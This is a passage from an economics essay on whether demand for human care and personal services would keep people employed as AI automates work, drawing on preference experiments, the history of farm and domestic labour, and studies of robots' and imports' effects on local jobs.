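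Most of these households are not owners. Two partners who each earn $81,000 are in the top fifth. Many such couples work in offices where AI may cut pay, and they buy a lot of education and childcare. The survey's evidence that the rich favour human services is therefore largely about well-paid workers.

What a small class of owners would buy is much less certain. Imas points to today's billionaires, who pay for handmade clothes, original art and hand-prepared food. Hubmer found that growing inequality between households slightly strengthened the income effect on demand for labour-intensive products, though rising average income mattered at least ten times as much. But both observations come from an economy in which most people still had wages to spend.

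Time also limits how much personal attention an owner can use. Suppose one person in 100 owns the machines, and the other 99 each want 1,800 hours of work a year. An owner who is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year. To employ all 99 in face-to-face services, the owner would need about 30 of them present at every waking moment. The limit is not absolute, because gardeners, cooks and tailors can work out of the owner's sight, and the 99 can also sell services to one another. Owners could also spend more without using more time by paying very high fees to a few favourite doctors, tutors and musicians. That would maintain labour's share of income but leave most of the 99 with only each other as customers.

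## Experiments and field trials: do people insist on a human?

Experiments can provide a little of the missing evidence on what customers would pay to keep a person doing the work. Researchers can give people a small-scale choice between a person and a machine, or change people's beliefs about who made a product. In these experiments, people value human-made art more, but don't pay more for computer games designed by a person. Many prefer an AI when they have to talk about themselves.

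### Wanting what others can't have

Imas's case for relational work rests partly on the wish to have what others lack. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, express this wish as an addition to what a good is worth to its buyer. In simplified form:

value to the buyer = v + α × (u − v)

Here v is what the good would be worth to the buyer if others' lacking it didn't matter, and u is what it is worth to the person who wants it most but can't have it. The extra term counts only if u is larger than v, and α measures how much the buyer enjoys having what that person lacks. If a poster is worth $4 to the buyer and $10 to someone who can't get one, an α of 0.5 raises its value to the buyer to $7.

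In Imas and Madarász's simplest experiment, participants stated the most they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenter announced that some people, chosen at random, could not buy one, the others offered nearly 50 per cent more. The researchers then auctioned the shirt. When they barred two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid almost 60 per cent more on average than full groups of six, despite having fewer rivals. But when they barred the people who had liked the shirt least, bids stayed close to those in auctions open to everyone. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the higher bids, since every auction had only one shirt.

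The researchers repeated the test online with a print of a painting by one of them. The 446 participants offered more when more people might lose the chance to buy, unless they knew that those people wanted the print less than they did. In another experiment, 100 people gave one price for a sale open to everyone and another for a sale open to only 60 of them, chosen at random. The median offer was 50 per cent higher for the restricted sale. Imas writes in his essay that exclusion roughly doubled what people would pay, which is more than the published article reports for either the T-shirt or this print.

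None of these experiments involved AI. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed. People valued human-made work 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and AI-generated work 21 per cent more. Imas concludes that AI work feels reproducible however few copies exist. His summary doesn't give the sample size.

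The two percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to the value of each kind of print, not how much more people pay for human work. Suppose a human-made print and an AI-generated one are each worth $20 when many copies exist. If only one copy of each existed, the human-made print would be worth $28.80 and the AI-generated one $24.20, a difference of $4.60. Pricing the AI-generated print 16 per cent below the human-made one would offset that difference.

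Exclusivity is also an awkward basis for mass employment. In the print experiment, people made the higher offers in a sale that shut out 40 per cent of potential customers. A tutor with three pupils may be able to charge more because many other families want a place, but this raises one tutor's pay without creating work for anyone else. If enough displaced office workers became tutors for every family to have one, the value that comes from exclusivity would disappear.

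### Labels and prices

In a more common kind of experiment, people see the same work with different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked paintings less, and rated them as less beautiful, profound and valuable, when they were labelled as machine-made. This happened even when participants said they couldn't tell human and AI work apart. Researchers have found similar effects for music and the credibility of news headlines.

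In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But they valued the human-labelled art more only when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made. The preference may therefore depend on customers comparing the two, which they might do less often once AI work is ordinary.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether such a preference affects what people pay, using real money in three studies of 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions, with a single attempt and no chance to test the result. Buyers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of a plain version. A randomly drawn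 price then decided whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's games. Games by 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers and graphic designers, also fetched less than the AI's. Knowing who had designed a game made little difference to the gap, which across the studies was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help people's games either. Buyers who had to guess put the probability that a person had designed the game at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for people's games.

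Conlon and Schwardmann's reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents on the 0.8-cent change. That rules out anything like the 62 per cent gap in the art exercise, but a preference for people could still be worth a few cents on a 40-cent game.

The result is bad news for designers whose customers never meet them. It is much less informative about nurseries, where parents know the staff and a child may be attached to one of them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between producer and customer might bring out a preference for human work that a label does not. All the human designers worked with an AI, so buyers were choosing between two degrees of automation.

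### Talking to a machine

Job interviews are closer to human services because the work consists of conversation. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that identified itself as an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

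Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 per cent of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a person. More of the AI group also started work and stayed for at least a month. The recruiters had expected the AI to do worse, as had the game designers. Applicants found the AI conversation less natural but were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend. Only 5 per cent ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

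Of the applicants given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer. This overstates how much they liked it, because applicants also want to be hired. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* points out that they choose the interviewer they expect to look stronger with, and those who chose the AI scored lower on language and analytical tests. Some may also have expected fairer treatment. Applicants who spoke to the AI reported gender discrimination about half as often as those who spoke to a recruiter.

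People may also prefer a machine to a human stranger when they want sympathy. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. In three studies, 63 to 76 per cent chose the chatbot. On average, participants expected a person to be more supportive but also more judgmental.

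In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with the chatbot or a person, regardless of their choice. Among participants who had wanted the chatbot, those who got it rated the conversation more highly than those who got a person. Among participants who had wanted a person, those who got the chatbot were somewhat more satisfied but rated the conversation no better in other respects. An AI scored the chatbot's messages as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in what people hoped for.

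The short conversation also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a person. People who had originally asked for a human shifted in the same direction. Preferences stated straight after a conversation may not last, so Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Preferences moved from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

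This matters more for forecasts than the initial choices do, because it suggests that a preference for people can weaken with use. It doesn't show that clients would leave their therapists, since the human listeners were untrained strangers typing messages and nobody paid for either option. At the start of the month-long study, when the question didn't specify a stranger, more participants preferred a human for personal matters. Shi and colleagues suggest that some had a friend or therapist in mind. Chatbots may therefore compete first with strangers, such as helpline volunteers, and only later with therapists whom clients have seen for years.

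### Jobs the public wants people to keep

Moral objections could protect care work even if individual tastes change. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first for today's AI and then for an AI that did the job better and at lower cost than people.

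Support for automation rose from 30 per cent of occupations to 58 per cent, so most resistance seems to come from doubts about how well AI works, which would fade as it improved. But Friis and Riley found about 110 occupations, or 12 per cent, that people considered morally repugnant to automate even if the AI was better and cheaper. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 2.17 for file clerks.

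People neither supported automating the remaining 30 per cent of occupations nor found it repugnant. Among human services, respondents objected strongly to automated childcare and therapy, but they were already more willing to replace cashiers than the technology allowed. Hotels might therefore lose their receptionists without much protest while nurseries keep their staff.

The survey has about 25 ratings per occupation, so the exact scores are imprecise. Twelve per cent of occupations is not necessarily 12 per cent of jobs, since some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand. A larger problem is that respondents gave up nothing by objecting. Someone without children, for example, can oppose robot nurseries without ever paying a nursery fee. In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article republished by a Chinese university, Riley accepts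 that the answers are hypothetical and that opinions could change. He expects people to be less comfortable with automation once it starts, so the survey could understate resistance as well as overstate it.

Opposition can also affect jobs through politics. If enough voters find automated childcare repugnant, legislators may require human staff, even for parents who would have accepted a machine.

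But the public objects much less to machines that help workers than to machines that replace them. About 94 per cent of respondents favoured using today's AI to assist people at work. In a care home, a robot that let one carer lift a resident, rather than two carers, would probably count as assistance. The home could use the saved time to cover vacancies, give residents more attention or employ fewer carers. A moral rule against replacing carers would not determine which option the home chose, or how many carers it had per resident.

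### When the machine is much cheaper

In the experiments on games, interviews and emotional support, people did not have to pay much more to choose a human. Friis and Riley described the better AI as cheaper, but their participants were not spending their own money. The size of the saving probably matters. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people who expected larger savings from an agent were more likely to be willing to pay for one. This is only a correlation, and people who like AI may also expect more from it.

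A client can keep the same preference for a human therapist and still switch to an AI one, as this invented example shows. A human session costs $100. The client would pay up to $120 for it and up to $70 for an AI session, and chooses the one whose value to them exceeds its price by more. In the second row, the client's income has halved, and so has the most they would pay for either.

| Client's income | Human session is worth | AI session is worth | Choice if AI costs $60 | Choice if AI costs $10 |
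|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $120 | $70 | Human (gain of $20 against $10) | AI (gain of $60 against $20) |
| Halved | $60 | $35 | Neither | AI (gain of $25) |

At equal prices, this client would choose the human in both rows, and would say so in a survey. If the client's income is halved and the alternative costs $10, the therapist would have to cut the fee from $100 to below $35 to keep the client. An experiment that offers both services free, or at the same price, can't detect this.

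Childcare may be different because some parents would refuse a robot nursery at any price. But they would not necessarily pay a person instead, since a parent who has lost an office job can look after the child at home.

Often someone other than the user decides whether a human or an AI provides the service. In the interview experiment, the employer's recruitment firm introduced the AI, and applicants' feelings mattered to the firm mainly if they led people to withdraw or turn down jobs. An insurer could similarly cover an AI therapist in full and charge patients $50 for a human one. Patients who could easily afford the fee would keep seeing a person, and many others would make do with the AI. If a public health service charged the same for both, the choice would depend more on patients' preferences, but the service would have to pay for the human therapists they chose.

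## The historical record: agriculture, domestic service and manufacturing

In 1900, about 40 per cent of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2 per cent do now, although the country grows far more food. Imas takes this as the model for AI and expects the forces that moved people off farms to move them out of automated production and into relational work. Long-run figures show that people did find other jobs, but for a decade farm incomes collapsed and farmers had no other jobs to move to. Domestic service, a large interpersonal occupation, nearly disappeared while its customers were getting richer.

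### A century of leaving the farm

Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, give figures for each stage of the shift.

| Year | Farming's share of workers | Farming's share of GDP | Work animals | Tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – | 21.6 million | Almost none |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% | 18.7 million | 0.9 million |
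| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% | 11.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 1960 | – | – | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% | – | – |
| 2000 | 1.9% | 0.7% (2002) | – | – |

Between 1900 and 1945, farming's share of workers shrank by about 2 per cent of its own level each year. During the post-war boom, from 1945 to 1970, it shrank by more than 5 per cent a year as tractors, mechanical harvesters and cheap fertiliser spread.

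Farmers' share of income was small long before most farm jobs had gone. In 1930, farming employed more than a fifth of workers but produced about a thirteenth of GDP, so output per worker was about 30 per cent of the level in the rest of the economy.

Job growth elsewhere more than made up for the jobs lost in farming. Between the censuses of 1910 and 2000, the number of farmers and farm labourers fell by about 11 million, while all other employment grew by about 100 million. Many of the people who left farming early went to work in factories. HumanProgress' *The changing nature of work* puts manufacturing's share of American workers at 15 per cent in 1880, 38 per cent at its peak in 1944 and 8.5 per cent in 2019. Employment in offices, shops, schools and hospitals grew for longer. Health care's share of employment rose from 1.2 per cent in 1910 to 7 per cent in 2000.

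Many families also changed jobs without moving. About 30 per cent of farmers did some work off the farm in 1930, and by 2002, 93 per cent of farm households had off-farm income. Farm households had once been poorer than average, but by then their average income was nearly $8,000 above the national average.

### When farmers could not leave

American farmers' gross income fell from $17.9 billion in 1919 to $13.9 billion in 1929 and $6.4 billion in 1932. They produced slightly more in 1932 than in 1929, so the loss after 1929 came entirely from lower prices. The prices farmers received fell by 56 per cent in those three years, while the prices they paid fell by 32 per cent.

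Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Stiglitz and colleagues (2012), in *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises*, argue that this collapse was the underlying cause of the Great Depression. In their model, rising farm productivity benefits everyone as long as workers can leave farming. Food gets cheaper, some farm workers take better-paid factory jobs, and fewer farmers share the income from food. If workers can't leave, the same rise in productivity makes farmers poorer.

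Suppose each farmer produces 10 per cent more, and a 1 per cent fall in the price of food raises sales by only half a per cent. If nobody leaves farming, the price has to fall by about 17 per cent before customers buy the whole crop, and farmers' total income drops by 9 per cent. If 5 per cent of farmers leave, each of the others earns about as much as before.

As people left farms in the 1920s, the farm population fell from 29.9 to 24.8 per cent of the total, but it fell by only 1.4 percentage points in the 1930s. Between 1931 and 1934, about 700,000 more people moved to farms than left them. Farmers had put their savings into land, houses and equipment that had lost much of their value, and with so many people out of work in the cities, they had little reason to leave. Delli Gatti and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which farmers bought fewer manufactured goods, factories laid people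 off, and the unemployed spent less on food.

Cheap food also left townspeople with more money, so farmers' losses reduced total spending only if farmers cut their spending by more than everyone else increased theirs. Delli Gatti and colleagues think this happened. Farmers were already poorer and many rural banks had failed, so they had little to fall back on. Townspeople could delay spending the gain, especially if they doubted that low prices would last.

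### Testing the farm explanation

Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2021), in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression*, studied how farmers' losses affected spending. They compared new car registrations, which are available by state and month, in the spring and summer of 1929 with those in the same months of 1930. Car sales fell by 34 per cent nationally, and by a further 5.5 percentage points for every 17 percentage points that the farm share of a state's population was above average.

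The damage was concentrated in states that grew internationally traded crops such as wheat and cotton, whose prices had fallen most. States that produced more milk and livestock did no worse than others. This suggests that falling crop prices, rather than some other feature of rural states, were responsible. Data from about 50 Ohio counties show a similar pattern, but it is less reliable and weakens in some versions of the analysis.

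Debt probably made farmers cut back more. In 1930, farm mortgages equalled 190 per cent of farmers' net income, while home mortgages equalled 39 per cent of other households' income.

Hausman and colleagues then estimated the effect on the whole country. With the middle values of their assumptions, the calculation is:

fall in car sales = 0.32 × 24.8 × 0.66 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 5.2 percentage points

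Each extra percentage point of a state's population living on farms was associated with a further fall of 0.32 points in its car sales, and 24.8 per cent of Americans lived on farms. The estimate multiplies these two figures, then multiplies by 0.66 to allow for lower incomes in farm areas. It halves the result because other people, left better off by cheap crops, offset half of farmers' spending cuts, then doubles it to include the further spending lost when farmers' suppliers also cut back. The final figure is about 15 per cent of the actual fall in car sales.

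The last two numbers are assumptions, and the result varies nearly sevenfold across their plausible values. Hausman and colleagues settle on 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in output during the Depression's first year.

When workers lose income, other people may spend more and offset some of the lost demand. How much they offset depends partly on whether firms cut prices when their costs fall. In 1930 the price growers received for tobacco fell by 23 per cent, while a packet of cigarettes became 2 per cent more expensive, so the cigarette makers kept the gain. An insurer that automates its claims department and leaves premiums unchanged would give its customers no extra money to spend.

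The recovery provides a better test, because a change in currency policy raised farm prices. In April 1933 the United States left the gold standard, and the dollar lost 30 per cent of its value against the pound within three months. World markets set the prices of crops such as cotton, so their dollar prices jumped. Overall, farm prices rose by 40 per cent between March and July, while consumer prices barely moved. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2017), in *Recovery from the Great Depression*, found that car sales then grew much faster in farm areas, especially in counties where farmers had heavy mortgage debts. They attribute 20 to 60 per cent of that spring's growth in output to farmers' higher incomes, again relying on assumptions about how much different people spend.

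Both studies give more support to the claim that farmers' losses deepened the Depression than to the claim that those losses started it. Delli Gatti and colleagues say farm prices began to plunge in August 1929, before the stock market crash. Hausman and colleagues use an index in which farm prices fell by only 2 per cent between July and December 1929, and by more than 20 per cent in the following nine months, when industry was already shrinking. They therefore argue that the farm collapse spread and worsened a slump that had other causes.

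Hausman and colleagues also review the rival explanations. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed tight monetary policy, but Peter Temin and Christina Romer doubted that it caused the downturn in 1930. Romer emphasised the stock market crash, and Martha Olney pointed to consumer debt. Giovanni Federico found little sign of agricultural overproduction in the 1920s, and Temin thought farming was too small by 1930 to pull down the whole economy. Even the highest estimate of the farm effect leaves about two-thirds of the first year's fall in output to other causes.

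Delli Gatti and colleagues credit the Second World War with ending the trap. It moved people into the armed forces and war factories, and 6.4 million more people left farms than arrived between 1942 and 1944. Veterans' benefits and wartime savings then helped them stay in the cities. Government spending also rose enormously during the war, so it is impossible to say how much of the recovery came from moving workers. Workers left farming much faster after 1945 than in the 1930s, but this did far less damage because other employers were hiring. Federal price supports, which began in 1933, also protected the incomes of those who stayed in farming.

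### Domestic service

Cooks, maids and nursemaids did interpersonal work that no machine could fully take over. Servants made up 30.5 per cent of American women in the labour force in 1900, according to *The Characteristics of Servants* (Stigler, 1946), and 17.2 per cent in 1940. Private household workers of both sexes fell from 6 per cent of employment in 1910 to less than half a per cent in 1990.

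Machines and businesses took over domestic servants' work task by task. Hot running water, central heating, refrigerators and washing machines reduced the housework. Food factories and restaurants did more of the cooking, and day nurseries looked after more of the children. Some of the work therefore went to other people. A modern childcare worker, for example, does part of what a nursemaid did, but for several families at once.

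The economist George Stigler noted that demand for servants should have increased as families got richer, more wives took jobs and more people lived in cities. Demand per family fell anyway, which he attributed to smaller families, household technology and the activities that households had given up.

In the appendices to Stigler's *Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900–1940* (1946), he compares the 48 states in 1939:

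full-time female servants per 1,000 families = 30.3 − 0.278 × annual wage + 0.046 × income per family

At a given wage, an extra $100 of family income went with 4.6 more servants per 1,000 families, but a wage increase of about $17 offset that. The equation explains only about a quarter of the variation between states, but it shows that richer states employed more servants at a given wage, while the country as a whole employed fewer as it became richer. Trammell's warning about studying medieval budgets applies here too, because a survey of rich households in 1900 would have been a poor guide to what Americans bought once they could afford washing machines.

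Servants' weekly pay rose from about $3.16 in 1899 to $7.22 in 1939, although the two figures come from quite different samples. Pay rose partly because shops and offices were hiring more women, so families had to pay more to keep a servant. This is Baumol's mechanism. It raised pay, but many families responded by doing without a servant.

Many servants had also been immigrants, and immigration fell from nearly a million people a year before the First World War to 44,000 a year in the early 1930s. Black women, whom many other employers refused to hire, made up 34 per cent of female servants in 1900 and 45 per cent in 1940.

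Stigler suspected that inequality affected the number of servants more than average income did. A society with many rich families and many poor ones has both people who can afford servants and people who will accept the work. The South, where incomes in the cities were very unequal, had one servant for every 10 families, compared with one for every 20 in the Midwest and West. But the South also had many Black women with few other job options, and Stigler lacked the data to separate the two explanations.

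If he was right, an AI economy with a few rich owners and many people without better job offers could bring domestic service back. A large number of these jobs would then be a sign that workers had few alternatives.

*An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, notes that much of the demand for servants in the South came from families with middle or even lower incomes. Myrdal warned that any fall in those incomes could put servants out of work. Hard times also brought more applicants. Stigler found that white women competed more for servants' jobs in the 1930s.

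### From steel to hospitals in Pittsburgh

As manufacturing shrank, services grew. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, calculates that the United States lost 4.7 million manufacturing jobs and gained 28.2 million service jobs between 1998 and 2019. The service figure covers everything from software to fast food, so it is of little use for studying care jobs, and Pittsburgh's experience is more informative.

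*The Next Shift* (2021), by the historian Gabriel Winant, describes how health care became Pittsburgh's main source of work as its steel mills closed. After the Second World War, the steelworkers' union won health insurance for its members and their families, and hospitals used the money to expand. When the mills shut, many young people left. Those who stayed were older and often in poor health, but union-won insurance and Medicare kept paying for their treatment, so hospitals and nursing homes kept hiring.

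The same kind of funding was spreading across the country. The share of American workers with hospital insurance rose from 6 per cent in 1939 to 51 per cent by 1950, partly because wartime wage controls led employers to compete for workers by offering benefits. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, and by 1970, 86 per cent of Americans had some form of health insurance.

A nursery in a steel town had no such protection, since laid-off parents had to pay its fees themselves.

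Winant also shows that the growing number of care jobs did not pay as well as steel jobs had. The new care workers, many of them women and a disproportionate number of them Black, often had low wages and unpredictable hours. Federal law did not protect union organising at non-profit hospitals until 1974, long after the steelworkers had won their contracts. Insurance kept up the number of jobs, but it didn't give hospital workers the bargaining power steelworkers had used to raise their pay.

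Pittsburgh could also draw on money from places that were still prospering, because workers all over the country paid the taxes that funded Medicare. If AI reduced wages everywhere at once, that tax revenue would shrink too.

### The comparison with horses

Some people think these precedents are too optimistic, because AI may do to workers what tractors did to horses. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) examines what that would involve. The number of horses in the United States rose through decades of industrialisation, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, and then collapsed. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

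Albrecht defines the human equivalent as zero demand for labour. No dollar that anyone spends could then pay for human work at any stage of production. A cup of coffee, for example, pays the barista, but also the roaster, the lorry driver and the people who built the lorry. Demand for labour depends on how much people spend, what they spend it on, and how much human work goes into those things:

labour income = total spending × share spent on things that involve people × labour's share of their price

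Albrecht supposes that AI completely takes over 85 per cent of the economy. If people spend the remaining 15 per cent on things such as elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30 per cent of that pays for labour, then labour's share of all spending is at least 4.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.30).

The arithmetic is correct, but 15 and 30 per cent are assumptions, so the labour share could fall below 4.5 per cent. Requiring a fall to zero is also too strict a test, because by that standard the three million working horses in 1960 would count as a survival. If the labour share fell from 60 to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to become about 13 times as large to keep total wages the same.

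Albrecht's stronger argument is that people who save money on an automated product spend it on something else. Displaced workers can move to producing whatever customers buy next, an option horses lacked because they had essentially one kind of work. He also cites James Bessen's research on early textile mills. Power looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that sales soared and textile employment grew for decades, until customers had all the cloth they wanted. Tutoring or therapy might expand the same way if AI made part of the work cheaper. Childcare has less room to grow, because a family with two children needs at most two places.

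Albrecht is encouraged that labour's share is 67 per cent in the American industries that use the most software and 55 per cent in those that use the least. This is weak evidence, since industries with many highly paid office staff would buy a lot of software whatever its effect on labour's share. The figures also come from a period when software still needed people to operate it.

Replacing horses also affected people's incomes. Delli Gatti and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch from draught animals to cars, lorries and tractors freed 23 million acres of farmland, which added to the supply of food when prices were already weak. Farmers who had grown feed for horses lost a market, much as a nursery would if AI took the jobs of the parents who use it.

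### What could be different this time

Farming's share of employment took 70 years to fall from 41 to 4 per cent. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 per cent of an occupation's workers retire each year. Farming could therefore have shrunk at its pre-war pace with few people changing jobs mid-career, provided enough farmers' children chose other work. An office occupation that lost half its jobs in five years would shrink by about 13 per cent a year. Most of the people leaving it would be mid-career, with mortgages they had expected to pay from their old salaries.

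AI could also affect many industries at the same time. In the 1920s, farm workers displaced by machines could move to Detroit's car factories, which still needed people. In the 1930s they no longer could, because the factories had lost too many customers, even though making cars still required workers. Similarly, if accountants, programmers and claims clerks all lost their jobs together, they would find fewer employers hiring, even for work that AI could not do.

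In the past, mechanisation also created jobs running the machines. Machine operators, assemblers and drivers grew from 15.7 per cent of American employment in 1910 to 20.1 per cent in 1950, while tractors were replacing farmhands. AI systems may need far fewer operators, and they may also do much of the work in new industries. More of the displaced workers would then have to find jobs in services where customers want a person, and many of those services sell to families who live on wages.

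## Natural experiments: local services when customers lose income

Over the past few decades, some parts of the United States have lost a great deal of wage income while others have lost little. Economists treat such losses as natural experiments. If the cause of the losses is unrelated to local nurseries and restaurants, comparing these businesses across the two groups of places shows roughly how the lost wages affected them.

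The effect on local services depended on what destroyed the factory jobs. Shops, builders and personal services also cut workers in places where factories installed robots. Where Chinese imports closed factories, local service employment held steady and eventually grew, but mostly by hiring newcomers at low pay.

### How many local jobs depend on one exported job

Economists call an industry tradable if it sells outside the city and nontradable if its customers are mainly local. A car plant is tradable and a bakery is nontradable, to take two examples from van Dijk, an economist who has reworked the best-known estimates. A national insurer's claims office is tradable, and the nursery its staff use is nontradable. The local job multiplier is:

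multiplier = extra nontradable jobs ÷ extra tradable jobs

In 2010 the economist Enrico Moretti compared American cities where tradable employment had grown at different rates, and found about 1.6 extra nontradable jobs for each extra tradable job. Van Dijk repeated the analysis and found 1.02, or 0.84 with a different method of isolating job growth that local conditions hadn't caused. The published article, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017), puts the figure at 1.6 to 1.7, about twice van Dijk's lowest estimate.

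Some of the wider disagreement is only about definitions. *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) includes the original job in its multiplier, so the figure is always one higher than a count of additional jobs alone. Estimates for local labour markets on that measure often fall between 1.9 and 2.6, or 0.9 to 1.6 additional jobs for each original job.

The number of local jobs that a tradable job supports seems to depend heavily on its pay. In the 2017 article, each high-wage tradable job supports 2.0 to 2.3 nontradable jobs, while low-wage tradable jobs have no statistically significant effect. This is worrying because AI threatens many well-paid office jobs. If the multiplier is the same size for job losses, a city where an insurer cuts 1,000 high-wage jobs could lose another 2,000 or more nontradable jobs.

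The multiplier may not apply equally well when a city loses jobs. A growing city has to build houses and schools for new arrivals, but those buildings remain if it later shrinks, and some people who lose their jobs stay and live on savings, pensions or benefits. The nontradable sector includes builders and shops as well as nurseries, so the multiplier doesn't show which local jobs would be lost.

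### Robots in the factories

Acemoglu and Restrepo have studied a case in which local jobs disappeared. In *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), they compare 722 American commuting zones, areas that approximate local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers during this period, but some zones were far more exposed than others because of what their factories made. In simplified form:

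exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × new robots per worker in the industry)

If a tenth of a zone's workers are in an industry that adds 20 robots per thousand workers, that industry contributes 2 robots per thousand to the zone's exposure. Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly measured each industry's robot adoption with data from European countries, so that problems specific to American industries would not distort the result.

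They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with less exposed zones. That is about six jobs per robot, too many for the robots to have replaced directly. Construction, retail and personal services also shrank. In one estimate, the share with jobs fell by 0.45 points, and manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 of that. About 1.8 jobs therefore disappeared outside manufacturing for each one lost inside it, slightly more than Moretti's multiplier predicts.

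Employment in education, health care and the public sector rose in some versions of the analysis, though the estimates were imprecise and inconsistent. This pattern fits how these services are funded, since customers' lost wages would affect a hairdresser more than a school or hospital that gets most of its money from governments and insurers. But it is only weak evidence that funding is the reason, because the services differ in many other ways.

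Wage income in the exposed zones fell sharply, but other income didn't change significantly. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the owners of the firms that gained may live elsewhere, as owners do in *The Reverse Big Push*.

A possible weakness is that the car industry accounts for 67 per cent of the variation in exposure between zones, so anything else that harmed car-making towns could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated the effects of robots in car-making and in other industries separately, and got similar results. They also found that the exposed zones had not had worse trends than other zones between 1970 and 1990.

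### Why imports did less damage to services

Chinese imports destroyed more factory jobs than robots did, so they should have hurt local services more if lost wages were all that mattered. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compares the effects of robots and Chinese imports in the same 722 zones between 1990 and 2015. The zones most exposed to robots were mostly different from those most exposed to imports, which made it possible to separate the effects.

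The table shows the change per decade in a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The house price data cover only 414 zones from 2000 to 2015.

| | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −1.4% | −5.4% |
| Jobs outside manufacturing | −1.4% | +0.7%, not significant |
| Working-age population | −0.6% | +0.5%, not significant |
| House prices | −2.6% | +0.5%, not significant |

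Manufacturing employed about a quarter of workers in the average zone, so equal percentage falls in employment mean that robots eliminated roughly three jobs outside manufacturing for each one inside it. This is more than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, partly because Faber and colleagues count total jobs, which fall when fewer people move to a zone even if the share of residents with jobs does not.

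The result for imports is less certain, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 1.3 per cent in jobs outside manufacturing to a rise of 2.6 per cent. But there is no sign of losses as large as a fixed multiplier would predict from such a large fall in factory employment.

Faber and colleagues explain the difference mainly by how much money each change saved firms. Their model uses outside estimates that firms save about 40 per cent by moving domestic work to China and 23 per cent by using robots instead. Larger savings let firms expand more and so buy more local services. With these figures, the model correctly predicts that robots reduce employment outside manufacturing and that imports raise it slightly.

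On this account, AI that saves firms most of a salary could do less damage to local employment than robots did. But the jobs that grew in zones exposed to imports were particularly in professional services and management, which AI may also take over. A firm that saves money by automating its claims office might therefore not hire more lawyers and managers. The growth also came only in places that already specialised in services.

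### Jobs for newcomers

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses data on individual workers to show who got the new jobs. It follows Americans from 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization, to 2019, and compares people from places with more and less exposure to Chinese imports.

During the 2000s, growth in other industries didn't make up for the lost factory jobs, but after 2010 it more than replaced them. Much of the growth was in hotels, restaurants, shops, local medical services and schools, where the same worker tends to earn less than in other industries.

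Few of the former factory workers moved into these jobs. Autor and colleagues found that the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants who were taking their first American jobs in the area. Factory workers became more likely to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, and less likely to work in another commuting zone.

A place can therefore gain jobs while a smaller share of its people work. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 700 of them with jobs. Imports then destroy 100 factory jobs, services add 140, and the adult population grows to 1,100. The town now has 740 jobs, 6 per cent more than before, but the share of adults with jobs has fallen from 70 to 67 per cent.

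Many of the new workers seem to serve local families and older residents who no longer work. Medicare pays for much of the older residents' treatment, as it did in Pittsburgh after the steel mills closed.

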